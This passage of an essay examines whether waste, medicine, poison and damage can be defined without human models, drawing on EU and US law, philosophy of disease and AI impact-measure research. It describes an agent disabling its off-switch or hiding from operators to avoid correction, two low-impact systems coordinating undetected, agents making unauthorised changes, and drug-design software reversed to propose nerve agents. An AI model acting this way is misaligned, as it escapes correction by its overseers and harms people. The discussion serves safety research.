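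In these cases, a court can find an intention to discard something even when nobody decided to throw it away. In *Paul Van de Walle and Others v Texaco Belgium SA*, fuel had leaked from the tanks of a Belgian petrol station, and the court held that both the fuel and the soil it had soaked into were waste. According to a summary by InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the court reasoned that a residue its holder cannot economically reuse without processing is a burden that the holder will want to get rid of. In *Porr Bau GmbH v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Graz-Umgebung* (2022), by contrast, farmers had asked an Austrian builder for clean soil from its excavations. The court ruled that Austria could not class such soil as waste if the builder did not mean to discard it and it met the conditions for a by-product.

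A rule based on intention seems to invite lying, since anyone can claim that they plan to reuse their rubbish. The CJEU reduces this risk by requiring that reuse be certain and by examining contracts and prices as well as the holder's statements. An AI system could read the same contracts and prices, but it would be using them to predict what people will do, so it would need a model of humans.

In the Shell judgment, the court also explains why the law defines waste this way. People look after things they want and may dump things they don't, so an object that has become a burden is a risk whatever its chemistry. A physical definition would miss this risk because it comes from the holder's indifference. If the village's engineer wrote "leave no more than five kilograms of loose metal at the site" instead of "leave no waste", the contractor could fail inspection because the mechanic had stacked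 his spare pump rods behind the shed.

### Medicine by presentation and by function

EU law defines a medicinal product in two ways, and a product has to meet only one. It is a medicine *by presentation* if somebody presents it as having properties for treating or preventing disease in human beings. It is a medicine *by function* if people may take or administer it to restore, correct or modify physiological functions through a pharmacological, immunological or metabolic action, or to make a medical diagnosis.

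These definitions come from Directive 2001/83, which the EU is replacing. InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) records that the successor, Directive 2026/2649, appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, and most of the reform applies from December 2028, Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* reports. Until then the existing rules continue, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026). The European Commission's 2023 proposal kept both ways of defining a medicine. But one of its recitals, reproduced in Parltrack's *Activities of Nicolás GONZÁLEZ CASARES related to 2023/0132(COD)*, called for changes to some definitions because of the growing number of "borderline" products between medicine and other sectors.

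The definition by presentation depends entirely on what people claim about a product. A packet of chalk labelled as a cure for arthritis is an unlicensed medicine under this definition, which is how the law protects buyers from useless cures.

The definition by function appears to depend much more on biology, and the CJEU has had to limit its scope. In 2007 the court considered garlic capsules, which Germany had classed as a medicine. Garlic affects the body, but the capsules had no more effect than garlic eaten as food, and the court held that they were not a medicine. If any physiological effect were enough, many ordinary foods would need a licence as medicines.

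The joined cases *D. and G.*, which the court decided in 2014, were harder. Two German traders had sold herbs laced with synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made chemicals that imitate the effects of cannabis. Germany's list of banned narcotics did not yet include these chemicals, so prosecutors charged the traders with selling unsafe medicines. The herbs modified physiological functions by a pharmacological action, but the court decided that they were not medicines because they did nothing beneficial for health and people took them only to become intoxicated. To reach this result, the court had to read "modify" as implying a benefit, an interpretation it could not have derived from measuring the chemicals' effects on receptors.

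US law relies on purpose more openly. An article is a drug if somebody intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or, unless it is a food, to affect the structure or a function of the body. Regulators look for the seller's *objective intent*, which they infer from labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances of the sale. The same bar of soap is a drug if a company sells it to treat acne but not if the company sells it for washing. Doctors often prescribe a drug for something its label doesn't mention, but since 2021 the rule has stated that a company's knowledge of this is not enough, by itself, to give the drug a new intended use.

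So legislators and courts, like the philosophers, have to decide whose intentions count. They look to the current holder for waste, mainly to the seller for drugs, and to the manufacturer for medical devices. A dispute over a brain-recording system confirmed the rule for devices. The Dutch firm BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records the brain's electrical activity. Its competitor Brain Products asked a German court to stop the sales because ActiveTwo was not certified as a medical device. The directive of the time covered apparatus for investigating a physiological process, and ActiveTwo plainly did that, but BioSemi said it was not selling the system for medical use.

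In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that equipment that measures how an organ is working is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. Otherwise, the court observed, sports equipment that takes such measurements would need a certificate too. Two recorders with identical circuits can therefore fall under different laws if their manufacturers intend them for different purposes.

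The EU has since gone back to physical descriptions for a few products. An annex to its 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers, for example, decorative contact lenses and equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull, even if the maker intends no medical use. A physical description works for such products because the risk is the same whatever the purpose. A badly made lens can scratch the eye whether the wearer wants to see better or change their eye color.

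### Two laws for one molecule

Warfarin, the rat poison that became a blood thinner, is regulated as both a biocide and a medicine. In rats and in patients, it blocks an enzyme that recycles vitamin K, which the liver needs to make working clotting factors. Rat bait typically contains 0.025 per cent warfarin, so a kilogram holds 250 milligrams, as much as fifty 5-milligram tablets. In the EU, the bait is a biocidal product because it is intended to destroy or control harmful organisms, while the tablets are a medicine.

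The dose alone does not determine whether the drug helps or harms a patient. Doctors track clotting with a ratio called the INR, which is about 1 in people who don't take the drug, and aim for 2 to 3 in most patients. Strokes are more likely at lower values and bleeding at higher ones. A machine could hold the INR at 2.5 without any understanding of people. But the target range reflects a judgement about how much bleeding is acceptable to prevent a stroke, and a patient who has already had a serious bleed may well judge differently.

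### Whether biology can define "poison"

Yudkowsky uses poison as an example of a category that biology does not mark out. Nobody can tell from the plant alone that hemlock is a poison, because the word describes what happens when a person swallows it. We could define a fatal poison as a substance that kills whoever takes an ordinary dose. That definition can be tested, but the same difficulty arises in defining "kills".

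He imagines one poison that destroys a kidney and another that destroys nearly all of the brain but leaves the body breathing. Most people would call only the second one fatal, because they care far more about a mind than about a spare kidney. A biologist who wants to predict what the body will do next doesn't need that distinction. If the second poison left the brain badly damaged but not destroyed, no experiment could settle whether the victim was still alive as a person until people had agreed which facts matter. On this argument, "poison" is value-laden in the same way as the "important side effects" of his cancer cure.

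The argument holds for borderline cases, but much of toxicology deals with clear ones. Cyanide counts as a poison on almost any view of what matters in a human life. An engineer could tell a system to avoid anything that disturbs a bodily function on a long list, and the system would avoid cyanide without understanding why. But it would also avoid anaesthetics and most cancer drugs, so the rule works much better for a pump than for a pharmacy, which needs to stock those drugs.

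### Boorse's reply from statistics

The philosopher Christopher Boorse thinks that biology can supply the missing standard. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977) he builds a definition of disease without, he argues, using any values:

1. Take a *reference class*, meaning members of one species of the same sex and similar age.
2. The *normal function* of a part is the contribution that it typically makes, in that class, to an individual's survival and reproduction.
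3. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below typical efficiency, or a limitation on such an ability that the environment causes.
4. Health is the absence of disease.

Cummins let the analyst choose which capacity of a system to explain, but Boorse limits the choice to survival and reproduction. By his definition, a sixty-year-old woman's kidney is diseased if it filters much less blood than is typical for women her age, whether or not this bothers her. If the definition works, someone might define a medicine as whatever prevents or repairs such shortfalls, and a poison as whatever causes them.

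Elselijn Kingma objects to Boorse's reference classes because statistics alone gives no reason to compare people of the same age and sex rather than people who drink the same amount. A heavy drinker's liver may be typical of heavy drinkers. Boorse answers that he is describing the classes that physiologists and pathologists use, and that choosing a class for describing bodies differs from deciding what is good for them. That is a reasonable defence of the practice, but it doesn't show that those classes are more natural than others. Medicine doesn't always use them either. The usual definition of osteoporosis compares a woman's bone density with that of young adults, so many women in their eighties have the disease even though their bones are typical for their age.

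Common diseases are another difficulty. If most adults have tooth decay, then decay is typical. Boorse added the clause about the environment partly for such cases, and he has argued that the statistics should cover a long period, so that a disease doesn't count as healthy just because an epidemic has infected most people. The definition also needs a cut-off, since some people will always be at the low end of any range. Boorse accepts that the exact cut-off is a matter of convention.

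Kingma's other objection concerns poison. What counts as normal functioning depends on the situation, so a stomach should be busy after a meal and fairly idle during a sprint. But nearly everyone's liver fails after a large overdose of paracetamol, so failure is the typical response to that situation and seems to count as normal under Boorse's theory. Boorse cannot exclude overdoses as harmful, because harm to health is what he is trying to define. However, his definition of health requires each part to be *ready* to perform its functions on typical occasions, and a poisoned liver is no longer ready. This probably deals with paracetamol, although someone still has to decide which occasions are typical.

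Critics also complain that the theory counts welcome conditions as diseases. A contraceptive pill suppresses a typical contribution to reproduction, so the state it produces is pathological in Boorse's sense. He accepts this kind of result. In his view, calling a state pathological doesn't imply that it is bad or that anyone should treat it, since those are separate judgements that involve values.

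This answer protects his account of disease, but it also means that nobody can derive a definition of medicine from that account. The contraceptive pill is a medicine, and so are warfarin, which makes blood clot less well than is typical, and anaesthetics, which switch off a function that everybody normally has. Doctors give all of these because somebody wants the result. Boorse's theory still gives no way to determine which of Yudkowsky's two poisons is worse, since it classes both as causing disease.

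The psychologist Jerome Wakefield combines the two sides by defining a disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*, where biology determines what counts as a dysfunction and people's values determine what counts as harm. This division suits a restricted system quite well, because the system could work on the dysfunction while people decided about the harm. Even a detailed model of a liver is not a human model, since it doesn't represent anyone's preferences or behaviour.

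### What drug designers measure instead

Drug designers already work in roughly this way, replacing "medicine" with a series of measurable targets. An early target is usually binding strength. If a molecule is present at concentration C, the fraction of the target protein that it occupies is

fraction occupied = C / (C + K)

where K, the dissociation constant, is the concentration at which half of the protein is occupied. A molecule with a K of 1 nanomolar occupies 90 per cent of its target at 9 nanomolar. A restricted system could search for small values of K, since nothing in the formula refers to people. But strong binding isn't healing. Donepezil, which doctors prescribe for Alzheimer's disease, and the nerve agent sarin both block the same enzyme.

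Designers therefore add limits on toxicity. Suppose the highest dose with no observed adverse effect in rats is 62 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The usual US method is to divide this by 6.2 to allow for the difference in body size, and then by a safety factor of at least 10, so the first human volunteers would receive no more than 1 milligram per kilogram. The 6.2 is based on measurements of bodies, but people choose the safety factor according to how careful they want to be.

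Such limits cover only the harms somebody thought to test for. Thalidomide, a 1950s sedative, killed hardly any rodents even at very high doses, but it caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies. US doctors have used it again since 1998, under strict controls, for a painful complication of leprosy.

A physical score for toxicity can also be reversed to search for toxic molecules. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, at a small US drug-discovery company, reported that they had changed their molecule-generating software to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. They made none of them. The program needed only a model of what kills animals, not a model of human preferences, to design a nerve agent. This contrasts with Kumar and Garrabrant's expectation that a sign error in a system without human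 models would be only a nuisance.

The last substitute is the endpoint of a clinical trial. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were known to be associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, so a system that searched for the steadiest heartbeat would have recommended those drugs. But a trial reported in 1991 compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo, using only patients whose heartbeats the drugs had steadied. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

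Researchers can count deaths instead, which is slower but much closer to what patients care about. Even then, people have to weigh extra months of life against months of nausea, and a side effect that is tolerable in a cancer drug would rule out a headache pill.

### Where a physical list works

Law does use purely physical lists and limits, mostly for hazards. In the EU, deciding whether a material is waste involves asking about its holder's purpose, but a laboratory can then usually determine whether the waste is hazardous. For instance, waste is hazardous if at least 0.1 per cent of it is a substance that the EU classes as a known or presumed human carcinogen. This test can ignore the holder's purpose because a substance's carcinogenicity doesn't depend on who holds it.

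A list works badly when people are searching for ways around it. As governments banned one synthetic cannabinoid after another, chemists altered the molecule slightly and sold the new version. In 2016 the United Kingdom moved from banning individual molecules to banning the supply for human consumption of any substance capable of producing a psychoactive effect. That definition covers tea and beer, so Parliament had to exempt caffeine, alcohol, nicotine and ordinary food, and these exemptions follow British habits rather than pharmacology. An automated search could easily get around a list as the chemists did, even without any intent to evade it, because it will select an unlisted molecule if that molecule scores better than a listed one.

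Lists also need people to maintain them. In the EU, governments and companies propose how to classify a chemical, a scientific committee gives an opinion, and the Commission amends the list. Disputes over an entry can last for years. In 2020 the EU listed titanium dioxide, a white pigment, as a suspected carcinogen when people inhale it as a fine powder. The EU's General Court struck out the entry in 2022, on the grounds that the danger came from large amounts of dust overloading the lungs and not from an intrinsic property of the substance. The CJEU upheld that decision in 2025. A system given the list in 2021 would have had an entry that the courts later removed.

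If a list of hazards omits one, that hazard is permitted, whereas a *positive list* permits only what somebody has already approved. Medicines law works like a positive list, since companies generally need an authorisation before they can sell a medicine. From 31 December 2026, the EU is also introducing positive lists for materials that touch drinking water, including the metal alloys in taps and fittings. The village's engineer could require brass from such a list instead of trying to think of every metal that might dissolve into the water. This requirement would also rule out a better alloy that an AI system had just invented, until somebody tested it and applied to have it added.

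## Replacing "damage" with a measure of change

A list of approved alloys protects the water from the pump's fittings, but the village also asked the engineer not to damage the well, and nobody could list every way of damaging it. Some AI safety researchers have proposed an approach that doesn't need such a list. If "bad change" can't be defined without human values, designers can penalise all change, good or bad, so that an AI system causes only as much change as the task justifies. To do this they need an impact measure, a formula that scores how much the system's action changes the world.

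Yudkowsky's cancer cure example shows why a measure of change is attractive. A system would need a long description of human concerns to separate the important side effects, such as the rise in serotonin, from the unimportant ones. A description that covers every change in the patient's body might be short. Yudkowsky compares this to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library of one book. A short program can print every possible string of letters up to a given length, but a program that prints one particular novel has to contain the novel. So a system that kept all its side effects small, and asked a doctor about the ones it couldn't avoid, would protect the patient's serotonin without any information about why serotonin matters.

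### Why physics doesn't supply the measure

Physics has measures of change, but they rank changes in the wrong order. Entropy is one candidate, because it rises in every irreversible process. The figures here are a rough calculation and don't come from the literature on impact measures. A room of 50 cubic metres holds about 60 kilograms of air. Warming that air by one degree takes about 60 kilojoules, and dividing by a room temperature of 293 kelvin gives an entropy increase of about 200 joules per kelvin. A one-kilogram vase that falls one metre and smashes releases about 10 joules, nearly all of which ends up as heat, so entropy rises by about 0.03 joules per kelvin. By this measure, warming the room by one degree is about 6,000 times worse than breaking the vase.

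The village pump has the same problem. At 50 per cent efficiency, it turns about 490 kilojoules a day into heat, which adds roughly 1,700 joules per kelvin of entropy. If a loose rod needs 300 joules to tear a slot in the well's lining, the tear adds about 1 joule per kelvin. A system that minimised entropy would give up almost nothing to prevent the tear, and it could reduce entropy much more by discouraging the villagers from pumping.

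Counting the particles that end up in a different place is no better. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) points out that every action or inaction rearranges particles, and that the differences grow with time. It matters little whether the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been. So a measure has to ignore most physical differences, and somebody has to decide which ones.

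### Armstrong and Levinstein's low impact

Armstrong and Levinstein give the AI system this goal:

U = u − μR

Here u scores the task, R scores the impact, and μ sets how much the impact counts. u has an upper limit that the system can approach without much difficulty, so no amount of success can offset an enormous R.

The measure R compares the world in which the system is on (X) with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on (¬X). The setup assumes that the starting signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it, which gives the second world a definite probability. R compares probabilities instead of actual outcomes because chaos can turn small actions into large effects. Suppose the system makes breakfast for a wavering voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and so tips a close election. Nobody could have predicted that result from the apricots, so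 the breakfast counts as low impact.

To ignore the positions of atoms, they describe each possible world by a list of variables and treat two worlds as the same if every variable agrees. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or even billions of such variables, in the hope that no system could gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is a full set of values for the variables, one version of R is the largest difference for any V:

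R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

This version can miss large changes. With billions of variables, any single combination of values is extremely improbable whether the system is on or off, so R stays close to zero even if the system shifts every variable, as long as the exact outcome remains as hard to predict as before. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would catch such a shift. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work.

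They also consider measures that don't need a list of variables. One compares how well a large set of different goals would fare with the system on and with it off. In a footnote, they suggest letting an AI choose a set that probably includes people's actual goals, but this would bring back the model of humans that a restricted system is supposed to lack. Another measure depends on detectability. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace presumably had little impact. Similarly, the system's impact is low if someone fifty years later, trying to tell whether it had been on or off, would need a great deal of data before the evidence favoured either answer by more than ten to one.

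But a low-impact system may be useless. Its owners could start with a very large μ, at which the system does nothing, and reduce it until something useful happens. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next might go straight past "useful" to "dangerous". They also describe a task that one low-impact system could not do, aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid. Their solution uses two systems, one to calculate the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical. Each system's impact is measured only over worlds in which the other is off, where the laser will miss anyway, so each impact counts as low. Together the two coordinates aim the laser correctly, and the asteroid misses the Earth. This works only if neither system detects that the other is running.

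### Reachability and the choice of baseline

The next proposals were simple enough to test. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two tasks. A robot that has to cross a room should walk around a vase, but a robot that has to make an omelette must break some eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

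reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The reward for making an omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase cannot outweigh the penalty for breaking it. The designer has to choose a baseline and a measure d of how far the world has moved from it.

Measuring change against the obvious baseline, the world as it was when the robot started, can lead the robot to prevent changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a toy sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that has to keep the world as it was will take the dish off the belt before the customer can get it.

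Comparing the world with how it would be if the robot had never acted solves that problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison creates another problem. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The robot does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break.

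Their third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, is the world as it would be if the robot had skipped only its last action. It penalises each change once, so the robot gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But some effects are delayed, as when the robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase is still whole just afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run both versions of the world forward, with the robot doing nothing further, and compare what happens.

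For the measure d, they first define how easily the robot can reach state y from state x:

reach(x, y) = the expected value of γᴺ under the best policy

N is the number of steps the robot needs, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 1, the formula gives the probability of ever getting there. A simple penalty is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, 1 − reach(current, baseline). It takes its maximum value after any irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking ninety-nine others. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all possible states s:

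d = average over s of max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

### A vase in a room of six squares

For example, a robot in a room two squares deep and three wide starts in the top left square and has to get to the top right. A vase stands in the top middle square and breaks if the robot enters. Going through the vase takes two moves and going around takes four.

A state consists of the robot's position and the condition of the vase. The robot can be in any of five squares while the vase is whole and any of six once the vase is broken, so there are 11 states. With γ set to 1, the robot can reach all 11 at the start, but only 6 after it breaks the vase. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, and the penalty for going around is zero. If the robot loses one point per move, it loses two fewer points by breaking the vase, so it will go around as long as β is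 greater than 4.4.

The penalty also increases with the number of vases broken, but by less each time. If we ignore the robot's position, two vases can be in four combinations of whole and broken. Breaking one vase rules out two combinations, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both rules out three, for a penalty of 0.75. Each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds less than a thousandth, and a robot that had already broken nine would have little reason to avoid breaking it.

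Krakovna and colleagues tried each baseline with each measure on small grids like this one, testing for interference, undoing rescues and magnitude. Penalising only the difficulty of getting back failed the magnitude test with every baseline. Relative reachability and a related measure that Turner had introduced passed all three tests when combined with stepwise inaction. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim that this solves the problem, since there may be other bad incentives that nobody has thought of.

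### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of which states it could reach. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. For each goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward for that goal that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, changes the reward as follows:

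penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

scale = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / scale

Suppose three auxiliary goals are worth 10, 10 and 20 if the agent does nothing, and 0, 9 and 21 if it takes some action. The penalty is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 and the scale is 40. With λ at 0.67, the agent loses 12/40 × 0.67, or about 0.2 points.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. If it applied only to losses, an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could hide from them and keep all its options without being penalized. The operators would then have trouble correcting the agent.

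Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random and tested the agents in five small gridworlds, each with a side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. Each agent trained for 6,000 episodes, normally with 30 auxiliary goals. The most surprising result is that five goals were enough, although none of them concerned crates or people. The researchers' explanation is that most goals depend on the same conditions. For example, breaking an expensive machine interferes with almost every plan that involves the factory.

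The version that learned without a model of its world failed one of the five tests, which required it to leave its own off-switch alone, because the penalty for disabling the switch was too small. If an auxiliary goal gives one point for every step the agent remains on, staying on forever is worth 250 points with Turner and colleagues' discount of 0.996. Doing nothing now and disabling the switch at the next step is worth 249, so disabling it now incurs a penalty of 1 instead of 250. Running both versions of the world forward corrects the mistake. Setting λ too high also causes problems. Reaching the goal square ends the episode, and with it every auxiliary goal, so an agent that earns 1 for finishing keeps only 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished.

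In 2020 Turner and other co-authors applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger set of puzzles based on the Game of Life. A single randomly generated auxiliary goal was enough to prevent many of the side effects. This is better evidence than the results from the small grids, but the agents still acted in a world of coloured cells that somebody had designed.

### From changes to permissions

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes the field as penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent does nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction as its baseline, with a set of imagined goals, but counts only losses, so it loses Turner's protection against agents that hide. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's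 penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, and adjusts the penalty's weight after each mistake.

Recent work on language-model agents, which read email and edit files, mostly defines damage differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "collateral damage" as any change that the user did not authorise:

collateral damage = changes made − changes permitted

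The minus sign here removes the permitted changes from the set of all changes. In an example from the benchmark, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. The comment counts as an unauthorised change even if it does no harm. Eleven models each attempted 201 office tasks, and they made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8 per cent. The rate was highest, at 38.8 per cent, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked before acting.

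Once somebody has written the list of permissions, a program can check for this sort of damage without human judgement by comparing the list with a record of what the agent did. Writing the list is the hard part, because the author has to know that a person who moves one meeting doesn't want to cancel the whole series. For ambiguous requests, the benchmark permits no changes.

Other researchers penalise harms they have already named. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for each other that sometimes harmed an absent team. In favours designed as traps, a penalty reduced the harm rate from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the rate at which agents did favours also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Some of the improvement therefore came from doing less, the same trade-off that Armstrong and Levinstein expected from μ. *RLVP* (2026) reports a better trade-off from penalising violations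 of rules such as reading a record before changing it. On its simpler tasks, violations fell almost to zero while the agents took about as many actions as before. On a harder benchmark, harmful actions fell to about a sixth, though the small model tested rarely completed the task with or without the penalty.

*HarvestBench* (2026) goes further towards human values by measuring whether an agent will give something up to avoid killing an animal in its path. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. It would be hard to design an impact measure that reproduces that difference without a reason to rank one animal above another, and people disagree about whether such a reason exists.

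One line of work stays closer to the original hope of stating tasks without human purposes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that an agent can use the order of its observations to learn which actions are reversible. Anyone shown two photographs of a vase, one whole and one in pieces, can tell which came first, but photographs of an open and a closed door give no such clue. A program can learn this distinction from video, without anyone telling it that people like vases. But it would also learn that adding milk to tea is irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish damage from other changes.

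### Whether these measures are free of human concepts

The six-square room can be used to test how much the formula does by itself. Suppose the designer also records whether the floor in the bottom middle square has a scuff mark, which the robot's wheels leave permanently the first time they cross it. There are now 20 states, and the robot can reach 18 of them from the start. (In the other two, the robot is on the far side with both the vase and the floor untouched.) It can reach 11 states after either breaking the vase or scuffing the floor. The penalty is 7/20 either way, so the robot takes the shorter route, through the vase.

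The same formula protected the vase in the first version only because the designer had left scuff marks out of the description. Turner's random goals also depend on the description, because each one assigns random values to the states the designer has listed. His result shows that nobody has to say which of the listed states are good, but not that the list is unnecessary.

Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 post listed impact measures among existing work that does without human models. A commenter objected that proposals for measuring side effects generally group states together, and that people choose the groups according to what they value. The commenter thought that only quantum field theory, and perhaps not even that, is free of human categories, so researchers who really wanted to avoid implicit human models would be working on quantum entanglement instead of vases.

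Another commenter replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of humans for its own sake. If a definition of "human-independent" leaves only fundamental physics, it is wrong for the purpose. The first commenter then suggested using quantum field theory as a benchmark, so that researchers could see where human concepts had entered. That is a sensible use for it, and the scuff mark is an example of what they might find.

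The reply seems right for restricted systems. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a system that can predict what its inspectors will approve. From a list containing "vase" and "floor", the system can learn that somebody thought these things worth recording, but very little about how to fool an inspector. The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's hope of a short description, because "all change" is short only if somebody has already decided what there is to change, and writing that decision down for a real village would take many pages.

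Stuart Armstrong, who had tried to define low impact himself, came to a similar conclusion in 2019. He imagines an AI system with four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light, but its designers can't remember whether the fourth turns on a yellow light or starts a nuclear war. Everyone would call the war high impact. But if the goal is only that no yellow light comes on in that room, the light is a catastrophe and the war is a minor event. Nobody would want such a goal, but it is possible, so no system can have a low impact on all possible goals, and somebody has to say which goals count.

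Armstrong therefore argues that a definition of low impact needs some human preferences. It has to include the advice not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about air currents. He thinks such partial preferences are enough, because people with very different politics and morals would accept that advice without having to settle their disagreements, as a full account of human values would require.

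Some readers thought he was asking for too much rigour. One pointed out that programmers often get good results on problems that are provably unsolvable in general, because the impossible cases are rare in practice. The same might be true of goals about yellow lights. Turner's experiments give this reply some support, since his random goals did protect things people care about. But he drew those goals from worlds with a few dozen squares, where a person might mention almost everything on the list. If the list included every air current in the room, most random goals would be about air currents.

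A commenter on *Low impact*, a page that Yudkowsky created, proposes leaving the list to machine learning by training a system to predict which changes people would call a problem. Even if "important change" is too complicated for the system to learn, it could learn "big change" and use that as a clue. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can treat each big change as having a 1 per cent chance of being important. Yudkowsky answers that a cautious system would send too many warnings. Ten people who each make 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day can deal with 440 items, so they would miss a disaster that the system ranks 1,000th. A restricted system couldn't use the commenter's method in any case, because a model that predicts which changes people will object to is a human model.

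### "Without damaging the well"

An impact measure does solve one problem with the well, which is how to distinguish the slot a driller cuts in the lining from an identical one torn by a loose rod. A penalty on irreversible changes treats them alike, but the driller's slot brings water, and the reward for the water can outweigh the penalty, while the torn slot earns no reward. The system can therefore distinguish them without information about what the owner wants, provided that the engineer has already put a value on the water.

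The baseline has to be chosen carefully. The water level falls every dry season, so a system that had to keep the well as it was in the wet months might try to stop other people from pumping nearby. If the baseline is a village with no pump, healthier children and shorter walks count as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving a system's intended output out of the comparison. The engineer could do something similar by comparing the well with one that supplies the same 2,500 litres a day without any wear.

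Choosing the discount factor, γ, also involves an unstated decision about how long people can wait for something to recover. Suppose one step is a day and γ is 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments. If the water level takes 30 days to recover after heavy pumping, the old level has a reachability of 0.89, and the penalty is small. If it takes ten years, the reachability is less than a millionth, so the penalty is nearly the same as for a permanent loss. Hydrology determines how long the recovery takes, but the longest acceptable wait depends on whether the villagers have other water in the meantime.

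Some serious damage involves only a tiny physical change. A crack in a well that lets in a little seepage from a latrine hardly changes the well's shape or the amount of water in it, but it can spread cholera. A measure with a billion variables would miss the contamination if bacteria were not among them, and one that included bacteria would also include thousands of harmless species. The engineer would have to give some species more weight than others, using weights taken from medicine.

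For a single well, she can probably do better with a list of permissions like the one for office agents. The contractor may bolt the pump to the top of the well, lower the pipes to the depth in the drawing and cut slots where the drawing shows them. The water level must return overnight to within 10 centimetres of where it was in the morning. A camera inspection of the well after the work must show no new opening in the lining, and a laboratory test must show no faecal bacteria in a 100-millilitre sample. Any other lasting change to the well counts as damage. A restricted system or an inspector who had never met the villagers could work to this list. But these terms would also forbid the contractor to clear out the silt at the bottom, even though the villagers would probably be grateful if he did.

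## Whether a system could arrive at these categories without being told about people

The contractor's list of permissions contains many words such as "pipe", "lining" and "opening". A contractor knows what they mean, but somebody would have to define them for a restricted system unless it had already formed the same concepts by itself. If it could also form the concept of a pump or of damage, the engineer would have much less to translate.

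The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives some reason to hope that a system could arrive at these categories without being told about people. The hypothesis is that a small amount of information about most physical systems is enough to predict how they affect things elsewhere, that this information largely matches the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn the same concepts. For example, a cup of tea contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, but to predict how long it will stay warm you need little more than its volume, its temperature and the type of cup.

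People seem to converge on similar categories. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before they heard it. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that groups on different continents form similar concepts, although their boundaries shift as explanations change. But all these people have hands, get thirsty and get tired of standing, so their agreement is weak evidence that a machine would form the same categories.

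### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. Their agents, Alice and Bob, each explain their observations using *latents*, variables that they infer rather than observe directly. Alice's latent Λ is a *natural latent* over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions.

The first is *mediation*. Once Alice knows Λ, observing X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

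P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because you can learn about one roll from another only by learning how the die is loaded.

The second is *redundancy*. Alice could work out Λ from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its photograph, provided that each patch shows some of the paint. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any sizeable portion of the gas has the same temperature and, once you know it, the motions of the molecules in one portion give you almost no information about those in a distant one.

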